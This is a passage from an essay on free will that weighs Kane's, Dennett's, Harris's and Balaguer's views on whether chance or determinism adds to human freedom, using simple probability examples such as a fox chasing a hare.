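Kokko compares her with the princess in Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?" (1882). The princess's lover has to open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a woman he will have to marry behind the other. The princess knows which is which and finds both outcomes unbearable. She signals to him which door to open, and the story ends there. Kokko thinks that if there was an even chance she would send him to the tiger, her choice of door matters less than the fact that she wasn't the sort of person who was bound to save him. Hobart would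 have agreed. But Kane could answer that she may become that sort of person partly by making the right choice now, when she could have made the wrong one.

In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett criticised Kane's theory. He argued that nobody could detect the difference if a pseudo-random process replaced the genuine chance in the woman's brain. She could never know whether she had performed a self-forming action, and Dennett doubted that her responsibility could depend on something so hidden. He also thought that someone could become responsible for her character without a special first choice, just as mammals could evolve without a first mammal.

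Kane's defenders, who include the philosopher John Lemos, can reply that a difference may matter even if nobody can detect it. If a friend were only pretending to care about us, we would have lost something important even if we never found out. This is a fair answer to the first criticism, but not to the luck objection. Whether the process in the woman's brain is truly random or pseudo-random, her reasons don't settle whether she helps or hurries on.

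### Thoughts that come by chance

Dennett had suggested a place for chance in decisions 25 years before the *Reason* interview, in "On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want" (1978), which Information Philosopher's *Daniel Dennett's Compatibilism* quotes at length. His model has two stages. First, a "consideration-generator" brings thoughts to mind, and which thoughts it produces is partly undetermined. The agent then rejects the irrelevant ones, weighs the others and decides. If she is reasonable, the considerations she kept explain her decision.

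Suppose a woman is thinking about taking a job abroad. She would turn it down if it occurred to her that her daughter would have to change schools just before her exams. In each minute she spends thinking, there is a 0.3 chance that this will occur to her, if it hasn't already. The chance that she will have thought of it after *n* minutes is then

1 − 0.7^*n*

The chance that the thought has come to her is 30 per cent after one minute, 83 per cent after five and 97 per cent after ten. Her decision is undetermined, because the thought may or may not come in time. But if it comes, her own judgement determines how much weight she gives it.

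She can also decide how long to go on thinking. Dennett thought such decisions contribute a good deal to our sense of responsibility. When we say "That's enough" and act, we know that we could have considered the matter further and may turn out to be wrong, and we accept responsibility anyway. He gave other reasons for favouring the model, including that it is an efficient way to make decisions and that it lets moral education influence what people do without being the only influence.

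But Dennett doubted whether the chance in the model served any purpose. He said the model put indeterminism in the right place for libertarians, "if there is a right place at all", but worried that indeterminism was harmless there only because it was irrelevant. Balaguer knows of nobody who has endorsed a view of this kind, although Robert Doyle, who writes Information Philosopher, defends a two-stage model of his own. Doyle thinks genuine chance is needed to break the chain of causes leading back to before we were born, and to give us ideas that weren't already implicit in the past.

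Kokko points out that with chance in the first stage, something relevant may not come to mind. The woman would have more concrete control if she were certain to think of her daughter's exams. But he makes an exception for minds that can't consider everything. People have too many possible thoughts to go through them all, so a random selection may be the best they can do, though it doesn't have to be random in the sense of being undetermined.

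Dennett made the same point about evolution in *Elbow Room*. He said evolution needs "an unpatterned generator of raw material, not an uncaused generator", so it could happen in a deterministic world. Doyle replies in Information Philosopher that quantum randomness was available to living things for billions of years before anyone wrote a pseudo-random program. This may be a good reason to think evolution has used quantum chance, but it doesn't show that determined mutations would have worked less well.

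Another of Dennett's examples puts chance into how a person carries out her decisions. It appears in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017), where Dennett answers Harris's claim that we can take no credit for what happens to the extent that it is undetermined. You must answer three questions correctly to save the world from a space pirate, using a machine with a yes button, a no button, a yes pedal and a no pedal. After each question, a quantum event determines whether a sign tells you to use the buttons or the pedals. The pirate asks whether Chicago is the capital of Illinois, whether dugongs are mammals and whether proteins are made of amino acids. You answer no, yes and yes, and the crowd roars with gratitude.

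The sign has two settings and there are three questions, so you could have made any of eight series of movements. Not even Laplace's all-knowing intelligence could have predicted which. But your knowledge would have led you to the same three answers in every case, so you deserve credit for them. This is a convincing answer to Harris.

The example works because the chance affects only how you give your answer. If a quantum event in your brain had been as likely to make you press yes as no, you would have deserved much less credit for answering the question about Chicago correctly. Dennett thinks brains have probably evolved to absorb random fluctuations, as computers do, without being seriously diverted. If so, chance might slightly affect the force of every keystroke and the tone of every remark without making anyone less free than in a deterministic world.

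### Being hard to predict

Chance may be an advantage if somebody else is trying to predict what the agent will do. Suppose a fox is chasing a hare and will catch it only by guessing correctly whether it will turn left or right. If the hare turns left with probability *p* and the fox knows this, the fox should guess the likelier direction. It will then catch the hare with probability

max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

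If the hare always turns left, the fox always catches it. The hare does best when it is equally likely to turn left or right, which gives the fox only an even chance of catching it. The fox will guess three such turns in a row correctly one time in eight.

The turns could also be pseudo-random, as long as the fox can't work out the pattern. Kokko makes this point about rivals and enemies in general, with Laplace's demon as the only exception.

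Dennett also thought that people need some protection from being predicted. In his 2019 lecture he quoted Harris's remark that "A puppet is free as long as he loves his strings." He agreed, but added that loving your strings involves protecting them from anyone who would turn you into a puppet. To do that, you need to keep your thinking private. A woman selling her house can keep her lowest price to herself whether or not determinism is true. It doesn't matter that somebody who knew the state of every atom could work out the price, as long as the buyer can't.

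The fox example is also a problem for the best defence of Dennett's lightning example, which was that chance limits how well anyone can predict and determinism removes this limit. If the hare turns by chance, the fox will be wrong half the time, however much it knows. If the turns are determined, there is no such limit, and the fox has "some hope of knowing" which way the hare will go. So determinism might help someone chasing the runner just as much as it might help her avoid lightning.

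In practice, a fox can no more work out the state of a hare's brain than a runner can work out the state of a thundercloud. But even in principle, less chance isn't always better for the agent. It depends on whether she is making the prediction or someone else is trying to predict her.

### Can Dennett's statements stand together?

The claim that determinism increases freedom is hard to reconcile with Dennett's remark, later in the same interview, that evitability is independent of determinism, and with his similar statement about autonomy in the 2019 lecture. In his reply to Harris, Dennett also described compatibilism as the view that free will "requires neither determinism nor indeterminism". He could say that freedom doesn't need determinism but increases with it, just as tomatoes will grow without fertiliser but may grow bigger with it.

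This fits the lecture and the reply to Harris, but it fits the interview less well. Dennett told Reason that there had been a "veritable explosion of evitability on this planet", and he called this explosion independent of determinism. An explosion concerns how much evitability there is, not just whether there is any. The example of the buttons and pedals doesn't fit well either, because a person would have no more control over her answers if clockwork operated the sign.

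If determinism increases freedom, we should be a little disappointed if physicists proved it false. But we would still be exactly as good at ducking baseballs and treating diseases as before. Dennett himself wrote that the solution to the problem of free will doesn't lie in waiting for quantum physicists to come up with the right physics. That advice is sensible, but it's hard to follow if how much freedom we have depends on what they find.

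It seems more likely that Dennett's answer about the lightning used "determinism" loosely to mean reliable patterns, as he did in the genetic example. He could then consistently say that freedom is independent of determinism in the strict sense, but he wasn't entitled to say that we have more freedom if determinism is true.

Sam Harris avoids this difficulty by making a weaker claim. In *Free Will and "Free Will"*, Harris (2012) said he and Dennett agreed that people would be no freer if determinism were false. He wrote that if he took Mandarin classes, hired a tutor and went to China, his efforts would cause him to speak the language. Adding some randomness to the process wouldn't make those efforts more effective.

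On the scale from 0 to 10, Harris's claim is true if a person scores 6 in both kinds of world, while the enhancement claim requires a lower score in the indeterministic one. (Harris would presumably give 0 in both for free will in the traditional sense, which he considers an illusion.) Dennett therefore has to show that chance reduces freedom, while Harris only has to show that it doesn't increase it. Balaguer would reject even Harris's weaker claim, because he thinks chance can give Ralph a kind of control over his choice of pie that determinism would take away.
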